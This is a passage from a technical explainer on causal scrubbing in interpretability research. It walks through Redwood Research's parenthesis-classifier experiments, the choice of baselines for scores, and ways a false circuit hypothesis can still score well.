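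Most of the remaining score probably comes from head 2.1, which experiment 2a leaves alone. It still processes a complete string that agrees with the reference on the horizon test, and that test catches most unbalanced strings. Suppose each of 40 parentheses is equally likely to be open or close. The chance that the string passes the horizon test is

$$\binom{40}{20} \Big/ 2^{40} \approx 0.125$$

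so a perfect horizon detector would reject about seven strings in eight without any help from the count. A researcher who wants to know what a score owes to a claim about one component should therefore run the test again with that component's output randomised, as the team did here.

The matching rule in experiment 2a also has a flaw that could lower the score even if the account is correct. Half the parentheses in the string )(() are open, and it fails the count( test only because of its first parenthesis. For any reference that fails the count( test, the program can use head 0.0's output on this string and combine it with the embedding of an open parenthesis from another string. Later components would then receive a proportion of one half and an open first parenthesis, as they should for a string that passes the test. Matching strings for head 0.0 only on whether they have equal numbers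 of open and close parentheses would avoid this.

### Testing the direction that encodes the proportion

Experiment 2b uses the split described earlier to test the formula φ(*p*) for head 0.0's output, taking the residual from a random string. The program exchanges φ(*p*) only between strings with the same `count(` result.

The loss was 0.53, almost the same as the 0.55 in experiment 2a. (The text of the write-up has 0.56, which would not change the conclusion.) Discarding everything in the activation that the formula doesn't predict did no measurable harm, which supports the claim about how the head encodes the proportion.

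Chan and colleagues point out that this result shouldn't make anyone more confident that the head computes the right proportion for each string. If the head computed a somewhat different quantity, swaps between strings with the same `count(` result would already have raised the loss in experiment 2a. The control experiment also suggests that if the formula had captured nothing useful, the score would probably have fallen only to about 84%, because the test would have amounted roughly to giving head 0.0 a random string. Experiment 2b therefore tests a small part of the model's performance in great detail.

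### A separate string for each position

Experiment 3a returns to the hypothesis of 1b but examines the horizon branch instead. If the informal account is right and the vector that head 2.1 reads at each position conveys only that position's horizon result, the vectors can come from different strings.

The program first picks a string for head 2.1 that agrees with the reference on the horizon test, and this string fixes the length *n*. Then it draws a separate string for every position *i*, requiring only that its result at that position is the same. Each string must have at least *i* parentheses. Otherwise the model could receive several end markers in the middle of a sequence, and the team didn't want to make any claims about that case.

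The score fell to 77%. The loss was 3.61 on balanced references and must have been close to zero on unbalanced ones to give the overall loss of 0.97. Given these losses and the accuracy of 85%, the scrubbed model must have rejected roughly half of the balanced strings.

The test is so severe because head 2.1 reacts to a failure anywhere. When the reference is balanced, every one of up to 40 positions has to look sound. If a fraction *q* of the permitted strings contain a stray sign of imbalance at a given position, the chance of drawing at least one is

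$$1 - (1-q)^{n}$$

With *q* = 2% and *n* = 40, this is 55%, so a property that is right 98% of the time at each position would give the wrong answer for more than half of the balanced strings. In the original model, all the positions come from one string, so a balanced string never receives a signal from another string.

### The role of the end marker

When the program replaces the vectors at all positions together, a high loss doesn't show which position caused it. The team therefore replaced the vectors one position at a time and traced part of the loss to the end marker, whose vector carries information about the last parenthesis.

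Under the revised hypothesis, the program exchanges these vectors only between strings with the same last parenthesis. The change lowered the loss by about two standard errors, which is modest evidence that it helped. The 77% figure for experiment 3a already includes this revision.

### The adjusted proportion

Many of the stray signals came from the attention that head 0.0 pays to earlier positions, which the informal account ignored.

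In the string `((((()`, for example, the part from position 5 onwards is balanced, so its proportion of open parentheses is one half and the position passes. But the four parentheses before it are all open. If head 0.0 gives them any weight, its average rises above one half and the position appears to fail. Experiment 3a allows the program to use the resulting vector for a balanced reference.

The team replaced *p* with an adjusted proportion that allows for this. For position *q* in a string of length *n*, let $b_{q,n}$ be the share of attention that head 0.0 pays to the earlier parentheses, which the team estimated from its attention pattern. If the head spreads its attention evenly within each part,

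$$p_{\text{adj},q} = b_{q,n}\, p_{\text{before}} + (1 - b_{q,n})\, p_{\text{after}}$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the proportion of open parentheses before position *q*, and $p_{\text{after}}$ is the proportion from *q* onwards. The adjusted horizon test requires $p_{\text{adj},q} \le 0.5$ at every position.

This test sometimes disagrees with the ordinary one, so the team had to check that the revised algorithm still classifies every string correctly. The proof uses the fact that the head always pays more attention to each parenthesis from *q* onwards than to each earlier one, which means that $b_{q,n}$ is less than $(q-1)/n$. The proportion for the whole string is also a weighted average of the two parts, with weight $(q-1)/n$ on the earlier one. Subtracting it gives

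$$p_{\text{adj},q} - p_1 = \left(\frac{q-1}{n} - b_{q,n}\right)\left(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}\right)$$

The first bracket is positive. If the string has equal counts, $p_1$ is one half, and $p_{\text{after}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{before}}$ exactly when $p_{\text{after}}$ exceeds one half. The adjusted proportion is therefore above one half exactly when the ordinary one is. If the counts are unequal, the two horizon tests may disagree, but the string fails the count( test anyway. Nothing comes before position 1, so the adjustment changes nothing there and the count( branch stays the same.

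With the adjusted proportion, loss recovered rose from 77% to 84%, and the improvement came from balanced references. The adjustment also explains one of the puzzles in the attribution plot, where head 2.1 sometimes pointed to "balanced" for strings that fail both tests. In )))))(, for example, the last parenthesis is unclosed, but the five close parentheses before it can bring head 0.0's average below one half. Head 2.1 then does not detect the failure, but head 2.0 detects the unequal counts. Across the random strings, the largest adjusted proportion predicted head 2.1's attribution much better than the largest ordinary one.

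The score improved mostly because the program stopped using vectors like the one at position 5 above, rather than because of those missed failures. Such vectors pass the ordinary test, but head 2.1 treats them as failures. The same adjustment made no significant difference when the team added it to experiment 1b, where the loss was 0.33 instead of 0.30. In that test head 2.1 processes one complete string, so it can't pick up a stray signal from any of 40 other strings. The error in the account became visible only once the hypothesis was specific enough for the error to affect the result.

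### More specific hypotheses that scored better

The vector that head 2.1 reads at each position is the sum of five terms: the embedding, the outputs of attention layers 0 and 1, and the outputs of the MLPs in those layers. Experiments 3c and 3d test the hypothesis of 3a, with the ordinary proportion, plus the claim that only the outputs of attention layer 0 and the two MLPs matter. Under this combined hypothesis, the embedding and the output of attention layer 1 can come from a random string.

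| Experiment | Strings used for each position | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | One for all five terms | 77% |
| 3d | One for attention layer 0 and both MLPs, and a random one for the rest | 81% |
| 3c | One each for attention layer 0 and the two MLPs, and a random one for the rest | 84% |

Both hypotheses claim more than 3a does, so they should have scored the same or lower. Instead, both scored higher, and the one that divides the vector most finely scored best.

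The explanation lies in the stray signals again. When one string supplies the whole vector, its terms can carry parts of the same misleading signal, which add up. When the terms come from different strings, one part of the signal usually arrives without the others, and the sum may be too weak for head 2.1 to react. For two terms *A* and *B*,

$$\text{Var}(A+B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) + 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

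Drawing them independently removes the last term. If they normally vary together, this makes their sum less variable, which Redwood Research notes can help a model when the variation was harmful.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a stray signal has two halves, and head 2.1 reacts only when both are present. At any given position, 2% of the permitted strings contain both halves and the rest contain neither. If one string supplies both halves, the chance of a false alarm somewhere among 40 positions is 55%, as before. If two strings supply them independently, the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 at each position and about 1.6% across all 40. The model performs much better, although the hypothesis explains nothing new.

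Chan and colleagues judged the gains illegitimate because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them all to come from the same string, as long as its result at that position matches. Using the same string for every term turns both experiments back into 3a, which scored 77%. A hypothesis should survive every swap it allows, so the team proposed letting an adversary choose the swaps.

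Experiments 3b and 3c have almost identical losses, 0.68 and 0.69. In 3b the loss fell because the team had found a better description of head 0.0, while in 3c it fell because the sampling destroyed a signal that the model normally has to handle. One can't distinguish these cases by the loss alone. The team noticed the problem because it expected a more specific hypothesis to do worse and asked why this one hadn't.

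In 3d, the output of attention layer 1 comes from a different random string at each position. When the team used the same random string for all positions instead, the loss went up. If they had run only that version, they couldn't have separated the effect of splitting the vector from the effect of linking the positions. Elsewhere in the study, it made very little difference whether the positions shared a random string.

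### Combining the two branches

Experiment 4 combines the detailed accounts of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from experiment 2b and of head 2.1 from experiment 3b. It recovers 72% of the loss, with an accuracy of 82%. Its loss of 1.22 is higher than that of a constant guess, which makes the 72% figure harder to interpret.

The team observed that this loss is roughly the sum of the losses for the two branches, 0.53 and 0.68. That sum counts the 0.30 loss from 1b twice, because both experiments build on 1b. The details in 2b added 0.23 to that loss and those in 3b added 0.38, which would bring the total to only 0.91. The two sets of details therefore increased the loss more together than the sum of their separate increases. One possible reason is that each earlier test left the other branch largely intact, so that branch could still reject unbalanced strings that the tested branch missed.

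### What the account still left out

The hypothesis probably omits a path through head 1.1, which seems to pass information about certain horizon failures to head 2.0. Experiment 1b leaves this path intact because head 2.0 gets a complete string. Experiment 2a treats the path as unimportant and fills it with information from a random string, which likely explains part of the fall from 93% to 88%. Including the path would make the hypothesis more complete, but head 2.0 would no longer have the simple role of reporting only the count( test.

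The team did not test its informal explanation of how head 0.0 computes the proportion, or test which MLP neurons turn proportions into passes and failures. It also kept the more abstract account, in which the adjusted proportion assumes evenly spread attention, instead of making a separate estimate for every pair of positions. Separate estimates would match the model more closely and might help predict which strings it misclassifies, but the result would be harder to read as an algorithm.

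Inspection had already revealed two of the facts behind the improvements, the check on the first parenthesis and head 0.0's attention to earlier positions, and testing showed how much they mattered. Allowing for the attention to earlier positions, which had looked like a minor imperfection in a plot, recovered seven percentage points. Other revisions made little difference, though the team had expected them to help noticeably. The team discovered the role of the end marker only because it looked for the cause of a high loss.

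## Reading and reporting the score

The final account of the parenthesis classifier recovered 72% of the loss, but this score doesn't show that the account explains most of what the model does. After publishing the results, Redwood's team added a comment noting that always making the same guess, regardless of the string, would have given a lower loss than the scrubbed model's.

### A constant guess on the same scale

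About 26% of the strings in the test data are balanced. If a program gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced, its average loss is

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

The loss in experiment 4, which tests the final account, was 1.22. With shuffled outputs at 0% and the original model at 100%, the constant guess scores

$$\frac{0.573 - 4.30}{0.0003 - 4.30} \times 100\% \approx 87\%$$

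Experiments 1a, 1b, 2a and 2b all had a lower loss than the constant guess. But for 1a, 2a and 2b the difference was less than one and a half standard errors, so only 1b, with a loss of 0.30, was clearly better. Every experiment that took head 2.1's input from a separate string at each position did worse than the constant guess.

The results look better when measured by accuracy. A program that always answers "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time, and the scrubbed model did better than that in every experiment. The same published results can therefore be reported as very different percentages, depending on the measure and the baseline.

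| Measure | Baseline for 0% | Experiment 1b | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Shuffled outputs | 93% | 72% |
| Accuracy | Shuffled outputs | 77% | 54% |
| Accuracy | Constant guess | 65% | 31% |
| Loss | Constant guess | 48% | −113% |

The scrubbed model's loss is so high because the model is often confident when it is wrong. In experiment 4 it was wrong 18% of the time, and its wrong answers had an average loss of up to 6.8, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 900 for the correct label. The constant guess has a loss of at most 1.35 on any string.

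### Which baseline to use

Redwood's team chose the shuffled baseline knowing that a constant, calibrated guess would do better. The team wanted to explain the model's particular guesses, and a constant guess doesn't explain them.

The team also argued that the final account remains meaningful despite its high loss. It expected that a simple rescaling of the scrubbed model's outputs, trained to make them less confident, would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose we keep only the scrubbed model's yes-or-no answers from experiment 4 and attach a probability of 82% to each, to match its accuracy. The loss is then

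$$-(0.82 \ln 0.82 + 0.18 \ln 0.18) = 0.471$$

This is about 18% lower than 0.573, so the scrubbed model preserves some information about the right answer, though less than "72%" suggests. A finer rescaling might do better.

Tao Lin, who wrote the software for the research, was not persuaded. Lin's reply, in *All of Tao Lin's Comments + Replies*, was that he didn't object to such evaluations in principle, but "you shouldn't expect anyone else to care about your worse-than-rock numbers" without extensive justification, including adversarial tests. (A rock, like the constant guess, responds to every input in the same way.)

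The two baselines ablate the whole model in different ways. Shuffling the outputs is a resampling ablation, while the constant guess replaces the output with the best fixed value. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) recommends the second approach, optimal ablation, for measuring the importance of any component. Applying it to the classifier's output separates two sources of loss. Of the 4.30 loss for shuffled outputs, 0.573 comes from having no information about the string, and the other 3.73 comes from confident answers that belong to other strings. A hypothesis can therefore get most of the score on Redwood's scale just by preventing confident mistakes.

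The 72% is not a share of the mechanism or of the strings. Redwood describes the percentage in its notes on the metric as "not very meaningful as a fraction".

The score is more useful for comparing hypotheses about the same model, on the same data and with the same baseline, as the team did with experiments 1a and 1b.

### Comparing averages, inputs and outputs

Redwood's score compares two averages, but a researcher can also compare the original and scrubbed models on each input. Let ℓ(*x*) be the original model's loss on input *x* and $\tilde\ell(x)$ the scrubbed model's loss when *x* is the reference. Let *p* and $\tilde p$ be the two models' probabilities for the possible answers.

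| Comparison | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average loss | $\lvert\mathbb{E}[\ell(x)] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\ell(x)]\rvert$ |
| Loss on each input | $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert\ell(x) - \tilde\ell(x)\rvert$ |
| Divergence of outputs | $\mathbb{E}\,[D_{\text{KL}}(p(x) \,\|\, \tilde p(x))]$ |

Suppose the original model has losses of 0.1 and 0.7 on two inputs, and scrubbing swaps them. The average loss is unchanged, but the loss on each input has changed by 0.6. Comparing losses input by input can still miss a difference when there are more than two possible answers. A language model could give the correct next word the same probability as before but favour different wrong words, and only the divergence would show this change.

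In a more extreme example from a reader of Redwood's posts, a network has learned to compute sin(*x*), and a researcher measures its squared error on data where every label is 0. If scrubbing makes the network compute cos(*x*) instead, the average error over a full cycle stays the same. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the performance even though the network now computes a different function.

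The developers replied that the researcher had chosen the wrong behaviour to explain. Her measure tests explanations of how well the network performs on those labels, and cos(*x*) performs equally badly. To explain why the network computes sin(*x*), she should measure its distance from sin(*x*). They added that matching the outputs wouldn't guarantee a complete explanation either. If two components each contribute sin(*x*) and a third subtracts it, a hypothesis that includes only one of the first two gives the right output but misses the rest of the mechanism.

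Part of this disagreement is about whether an explanation has to reproduce a model's noise. Redwood thinks it doesn't, so it compares average losses. The reader thought an explanation was obviously bad if it made the model compute a radically different function, and suggested preferring hypotheses that preserve both the loss and the outputs. The developers encouraged people to check several measures, because a circuit that does well on only one has probably been fitted to it.

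For the parenthesis classifier on random strings, the dispute makes little difference to accuracy. The original model is almost always right, so the scrubbed model agrees with it about as often as it gives the correct answer. The dispute would matter more for the tricky strings, because the classifier makes more mistakes on them. A hypothesis could match the classifier's average loss on those strings without identifying which ones it misclassifies. Identifying them requires explaining the irregularities that Redwood was willing to leave out.

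Researchers can also score a hypothesis by its worst experiment instead of by the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that this stops errors from cancelling out, but probably gives less information about how wrong the hypothesis is.

### How ablation choices change the score

Scores for circuits in larger models also depend on the details of the test. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* listed six choices in how to ablate parts of a transformer, including whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and what to replace their activations with. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

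Its main example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The score compares how strongly the model prefers the correct name to the other one before and after the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The original study reported that the circuit preserved 87% of this preference. Some small changes to the test raised the score, and others lowered it.

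| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from other prompts instead of mean activations | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of only those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Calculate the mean activations from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the two averages | Substantially higher |

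Ablating edges at specific positions matches the original claim about the circuit most closely, but it gave a median score well above 100%. A circuit can score above 100% if it prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does, for example because the ablation removed components that reduce that preference.

The score depends on whether the preferences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's preferences are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the actual data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, the scores varied widely, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

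The same work explains why Conmy and colleagues' search recovered the known circuits of two compiled networks only when it replaced activations with zeros. In the network that computes the share of tokens that are x, one disputed edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Swapping activations between inputs therefore leaves this information intact, while setting them to zero destroys it. The search appeared to fail under resampling because the reference circuit included this edge, which is right for zero ablation but not for resampling. With the reference circuit redefined to suit resampling, all three search methods that the study tested recovered it perfectly.

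Causal scrubbing, which these experiments didn't include, settles some of the choices by always resampling and by deriving the swaps from the hypothesis. But the researcher still chooses the dataset, the measure and how to divide up the graph. Experiment 3c showed that dividing the graph differently can raise the score without improving the explanation.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed a benchmark to make results easier to compare. It has two tracks, four tasks and five models, and favours methods that recover the relevant causal pathways precisely and concisely. Researchers still have to decide which ablation suits a particular claim.

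A researcher can also put a score in context by testing rival hypotheses of the same form. Experiment 1b assigns the count( test to two of the classifier's six heads and the horizon test to a third, which is one of 60 possible assignments. If this assignment outscored the other 59, a randomly chosen assignment would have had a 1 in 60 chance, or about 1.7%, of doing the same. This would be good evidence that these heads have distinct roles, though all 60 hypotheses could still describe those roles inaccurately.

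### Whether the scores are worth having

Buck Shlegeris wrote in a comment on Redwood Research's main post that his biggest regret about the project was thinking he knew how to interpret its numbers. He credited Tao Lin and others with pressing him on this. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he didn't know whether the lower scores meant that the explanations were nearly good enough or practically useless.

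Even a score of 95% is hard to interpret without the baseline. For the parenthesis classifier, it corresponds to a loss of 0.215, which is only about 62% lower than the constant guess's loss.

Shlegeris proposed using the scores to search for explanations but judging the final result by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart different mechanisms the model uses. He compared this to training language models to predict text but judging them largely by whether they write plausible text. In a later review he still called the metric the most reasonable one available by a wide margin. However, he thought the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to stop working on interpretability a few months later. He said few others had adopted the method, probably because it is annoying to implement, it makes explanations look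 bad, and researchers in the field put little emphasis on checking whether explanations are faithful.

Lawrence Chan replied that people had used the method more than this suggested. He said it had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including in his own check of a modular arithmetic network, and that two researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability challenges. He agreed that low scores had discouraged wider use. Another commenter worried that the method is too strict a test for accepting a circuit.

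Chan's examples support using the method on small models, where a researcher can write a detailed hypothesis and generate as many inputs as she needs. They don't establish what an intermediate score means. Shlegeris's practical tests avoid that problem because an input either causes the model to make a mistake or doesn't. But a prediction can succeed without identifying the mechanism, as happened with the attention heads Li and colleagues studied. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm the network runs therefore still needs to intervene on its parts.

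### What to report

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who make causal claims about networks should state the assumptions behind them. An experiment shows what changed after an intervention, but concluding that a particular mechanism was responsible requires further assumptions. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

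Lin and Liu's evidence that researchers neglect this is suggestive but limited. None of the ten papers they selected had a dedicated section on such assumptions. They report the same for 30 more, but the coders read only the abstracts and basic details of those papers, so they couldn't tell what the main texts contain. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that a compulsory section could turn into boilerplate.

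They don't discuss causal scrubbing, but the assumptions they list for activation patching apply to it. One is that the hypothesis includes every relevant route through the network, which is probably false for the parenthesis account because it omits the path through head 1.1. Another is that patching doesn't activate normally dormant routes, which is a concern when a run combines activations from up to 51 strings. A third is that the measure captures the behaviour in question.

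A useful report on a causal scrubbing experiment would include at least the following.

| What to state | Details for the parenthesis study |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and dataset | Average loss on random strings, 26% of them balanced |
| Rewrites of the model graph | Which terms share a node, and how φ(*p*) splits head 0.0's output |
| Baselines | 0.0003 for the original model, 4.30 for shuffled outputs, 0.573 for a constant guess |
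| Sampling choices | Which unimportant inputs share a random string, and which positions use separate ones |
| Precision | 2,000 scrubbed inputs and a standard error for each loss |
| Other versions tried | The lower scores before each revision, and the gains the team rejected |
| Causal assumptions | No important route is missing, and mixed activations don't trigger unusual behaviour |

The report should also give the exact formula for the percentage, because Redwood's posts contain two versions. One divides by the difference between the shuffled loss and the original loss, and the other divides by the shuffled loss alone. They agree for the parenthesis classifier because its original loss is almost zero. For a model with an original loss of 3, a scrubbed loss of 5 and a shuffled loss of 10, the first gives 71% and the second gives 80%.

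The standard error should include the error in the baseline, since the shuffled loss is also an estimate. If the errors in the two losses are independent, the 72% for experiment 4 has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. This reflects only random variation between runs, not how much the score would change with a different dataset or sampling method.

Readers need to know about unsuccessful versions because the best of many attempts can look good by chance. If a researcher tests ten equally good hypotheses and measures each one's loss with a standard error of 0.05, the lowest measured loss will on average be about 0.08 below the true value. She can correct for this by testing the chosen hypothesis again on fresh strings.

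## False accounts that pass the test, and how to catch them

Retesting a hypothesis on fresh strings guards against a score that was high by chance. But some false hypotheses score well on any number of fresh strings, because the task, the data or the sampling hides their errors. These cases are easiest to study when the researcher already knows the algorithm.

### Graphs with a known algorithm

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer and colleagues wrote small computational graphs by hand, so they knew which hypotheses were true. Their first graph adds four digits from left to right, as $((x_0 + x_1) + x_2) + x_3$. They tested 24 hypotheses about it, one for each order of the digits, and measured the squared error over 10,000 resampled inputs.

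Causal scrubbing did well here. The correct order had no error, and swapping the first two digits made no difference, as expected, because their sum is the same in either order. Among the other orders, the error rose with the number of steps the hypothesis got wrong. Shuffled answers had an error of 68.2.

The error rises gradually as the hypothesis gets more digits wrong. Suppose the program makes swaps only at the node that adds the first two digits. If the hypothesis is that the node holds $x_0 + x_1$, the swaps are harmless. With $x_0 + x_2$, one of the two digits is right, and the average squared error is 24.75. With $x_2 + x_3$, neither digit is right, and the error is 33.

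### Different algorithms with the same answers

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two hypotheses that permit the same swaps. Another of Scheurer and colleagues' graphs takes two digits from 1 to 9 and computes whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$. They tested a hypothesis with a single node for "$x_0 > x_1$", and its error was zero, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. A researcher could easily conclude that the graph compares the digits directly, although it takes reciprocals first. She would then predict the wrong output when only one number is negative. For example, if $x_0 = -1$ and $x_1 = 1$, then $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ is true but $x_0 > x_1$ is false.

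The hypothesis is only that this part of the graph computes some function with the same answers, so it isn't exactly false. Scheurer and colleagues found that people easily forget this limit when the task has an obvious algorithm.

Splitting the hypothesis into more nodes often helps catch a false account. If a network sorts lists of four numbers, the hypothesis "this network sorts the list" fits both mergesort and quicksort. Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Quicksort takes one number, say the first, and separates the others into smaller and larger ones. A researcher who believes the network uses mergesort can add the claim that a certain node holds the first half of the list in sorted order. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, that would be 1, 3. The program can then replace the node's activation with its activation on the list 1, 3, 4, 2, which has the same sorted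 first half.

If the network runs quicksort and the node holds the numbers smaller than the list's first number, the node holds 1 and 2 for the original list but nothing for the replacement. After the swap, 1 and 2 are missing from the answer, and the loss goes up.

Adding nodes doesn't rule out the reciprocals. A node that holds $1/x_0$ allows exactly the same swaps as one that holds $x_0$, because two inputs that agree on one value also agree on the other. To test how a node encodes a value, the researcher has to predict the activation with a formula and resample the residual, as Redwood's team did with φ(*p*).

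### Properties that occur together

Two properties that always coincide in the dataset also permit the same swaps, so the test cannot distinguish them. Redwood Research lists this among the method's limitations and adds that a hypothesis that names the wrong property will still do well if the two only tend to coincide.

The size of the problem is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model's answer is property A, which is always correct, but the hypothesis says that the model uses property B. Each property is true of half the inputs, and they agree on a fraction *r* of them. The program replaces each input with one that has the same B. The answer is wrong if A differs from B in exactly one of the two inputs, which happens with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Shuffled answers are wrong half the time, so

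$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{2r(1-r)}{1/2} = (2r-1)^2$$

If the properties agree on 95% of inputs, the false hypothesis recovers 81%. If they agree on 99%, it recovers 96%.

The parenthesis task contains a perfect correlation of this kind. In a string with equally many open and close parentheses, the surplus of open ones before any point equals the surplus of close ones after it, so counting from the left gives the same value at every point as counting from the right. A researcher therefore needs to test strings with unequal counts to find out which way the classifier counts.

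The remedy is to add inputs on which the properties differ, but somebody first has to think of the rival property.

### Errors that cancel out

Scheurer and colleagues also found false hypotheses that give different answers from the graph and still pass the test. In their simplest example, the input is two bits, and the correct label is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ. The model always returns the first bit, but under the hypothesis, it returns the second.

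The program can replace any input with one that has the same second bit. The first bit is then random, so the model's answer is random too.

| Input | Label | Model's answer | Model's error | Average error after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 before and after scrubbing, which Scheurer and colleagues count as 100% recovery. (Strictly, the formula gives 0/0, because shuffled answers also have an error of 0.5.) The two right-hand columns show that scrubbing made the model worse on two inputs and better on the other two, so the changes cancelled out in the average.

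The model in this example does no better than chance, so Scheurer and colleagues built a second model that does better. The input is three digits from 0 to 9 followed by a fourth number that is either +1 or −1. The label is the sum of all four. The model outputs the sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. Under the hypothesis, the model ignores the fourth number, so the program can replace that number at random.

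In half of the runs, the replacement equals the original, and the error stays at 2. In a quarter, −1 replaces +1, which lowers the answer by 2 and happens to correct it. In the remaining quarter, +1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4. The average is

$$0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$$

Shuffled answers have an error of 6.0, so the hypothesis again recovers 100%. If the researcher averages the error separately for each input, she gets 1 for inputs ending in +1 and 3 for inputs ending in −1. The original model had an average error of 2 for both.

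A different measure wouldn't necessarily have exposed the false hypothesis. The average squared error rises by half, from 4 to 6, but the hypothesis would still recover 96% because shuffled answers have a squared error of 55.5.

Cancellation requires a model that makes mistakes, since scrubbing can't improve on perfect answers. The parenthesis classifier makes almost none on random strings, so scrubbing could lower its average loss only slightly. Scheurer and colleagues advise caution with models that generalise poorly, and recommend checking the loss on individual inputs. Redwood's researchers told them that Redwood had started doing this.

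### Parts that hold the model back

A hypothesis can also score well because it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Redwood gives the example of a model with a heuristic that doesn't always apply and other components that suppress it. On inputs where the heuristic does apply, the suppression only hurts performance. A hypothesis that omits the suppressing components will overestimate how much the heuristic contributes.

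Suppose a model's preference for the right answer is 4, the sum of three parts: 4 from a heuristic, 2 from a second mechanism and −2 from a component that suppresses the heuristic. If a hypothesis includes only the heuristic, and resampling reduces the average contribution of each of the other two parts to zero, the average preference is still 4. The hypothesis therefore appears complete, although it misses two of the three parts.

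Some researchers also run the opposite check, removing the parts they call relevant. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) confirms that this destroys the model's performance, although it validates its circuits mainly with mean ablation because they aren't fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. The removal check catches circuits that the model doesn't need, but it wouldn't help here, because removing the heuristic leaves 2 − 2 = 0, as the incomplete hypothesis predicts. The researcher would have to restore the suppressing component by itself, which lowers the preference to 2, or test inputs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

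In another of Redwood's examples, the hypothesis uses information that the model doesn't have. The model's task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model can't compute. In rounds marked "easy" it guesses, and in rounds marked "hard", which count for much more, it answers "I don't know". A false hypothesis could be that the model outputs its guess in easy rounds and the correct bit in hard ones.

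If the correct bit in a hard round is 1, the program can then use an easy round in which the model predicted 1. This gives a correct answer in about half of the hard rounds, so the scrubbed model scores much better overall than the original, even though it does worse in easy rounds. If a result is above 100%, the researcher should check whether any variable in her hypothesis depends on the correct answer in a way that the model couldn't compute.

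### Noise that averages out

The puzzling gains in experiments 3c and 3d came from sampling related terms independently. The same effect appears in a toy model that Redwood uses to study neurons that store two quantities at once. The model computes

$$(c x_1 + d x_2)^2 + e = c^2x_1^2 + d^2x_2^2 + 2cd\,x_1x_2 + e$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task needs only the two squares. The term $2cd\,x_1x_2$ is interference, which the model tolerates because it has a single neuron for both quantities.

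An honest hypothesis says that the squares explain the model's performance and that the interference is noise. The program takes the interference from a random input, where it has the same variance, $4c^2d^2$, so the average loss barely changes. But the researcher can also write the interference as two equal halves, each $cd\,x_1x_2$, and have the program draw them from different inputs. The variance of their sum is then

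$$c^2d^2 + c^2d^2 = 2c^2d^2$$

Redrawing the graph halves the noise, although the graph still computes the same function. With ten equal pieces, only a tenth of the noise would remain. This improvement could hide the fact that the account omits something useful elsewhere in the model.

A researcher can guard against this by rerunning the test with all the pieces drawn from the same input. If the loss rises, the better score came from breaking up the noise.

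### Letting an opponent look for the weakness

In several of these examples, the hypothesis omits a relationship that would have lowered the score. Redwood proposes adversarial validation, in which an opponent tries to change the predicted loss by adding details to the hypothesis. If the account is complete, the opponent should find nothing important to add. In the suppressed-heuristic example, the opponent adds the suppressing component, and the preference falls from 4 to 2. In the hash example, the opponent adds the difference between easy and hard rounds, so the program can no longer exchange them, and the false gain disappears.

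Redwood's researchers also discussed a second kind of opponent, who leaves the hypothesis unchanged and picks the most damaging swaps it permits, since a true hypothesis should survive them all. A calculation for Scheurer and colleagues' two examples shows that the two kinds of opponent catch different mistakes.

| Who chooses the swaps | Error in the XOR example | Error in the sum with an offset |
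|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the original model) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Random choice, as in causal scrubbing | 0.5 | 2 |
| Opponent adds details, then random choice | 0.75 | 2 |
| Opponent picks one replacement for each claimed value | 0.5 | 3 |
| Opponent picks a replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |

In the XOR example, the opponent can add the claim that the first bit matters whenever the second bit is 1. The program can then exchange only 00 and 10. Their average error rises to 0.5, while the error on 01 and 11 stays at 1, so the overall average is 0.75. In the sum, no added detail changes the average, because on average a −1 replaces a +1 as often as a +1 replaces a −1. The opponent has to use +1 every time, which gives an error of 2 on half of the inputs and 4 on the rest.

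Neither opponent can expose a hypothesis that is wrong only on inputs outside the dataset. The input-by-input version can also be too strict. No readable hypothesis fits a real network perfectly, so a determined opponent will nearly always find a swap that does damage, and the researcher still has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

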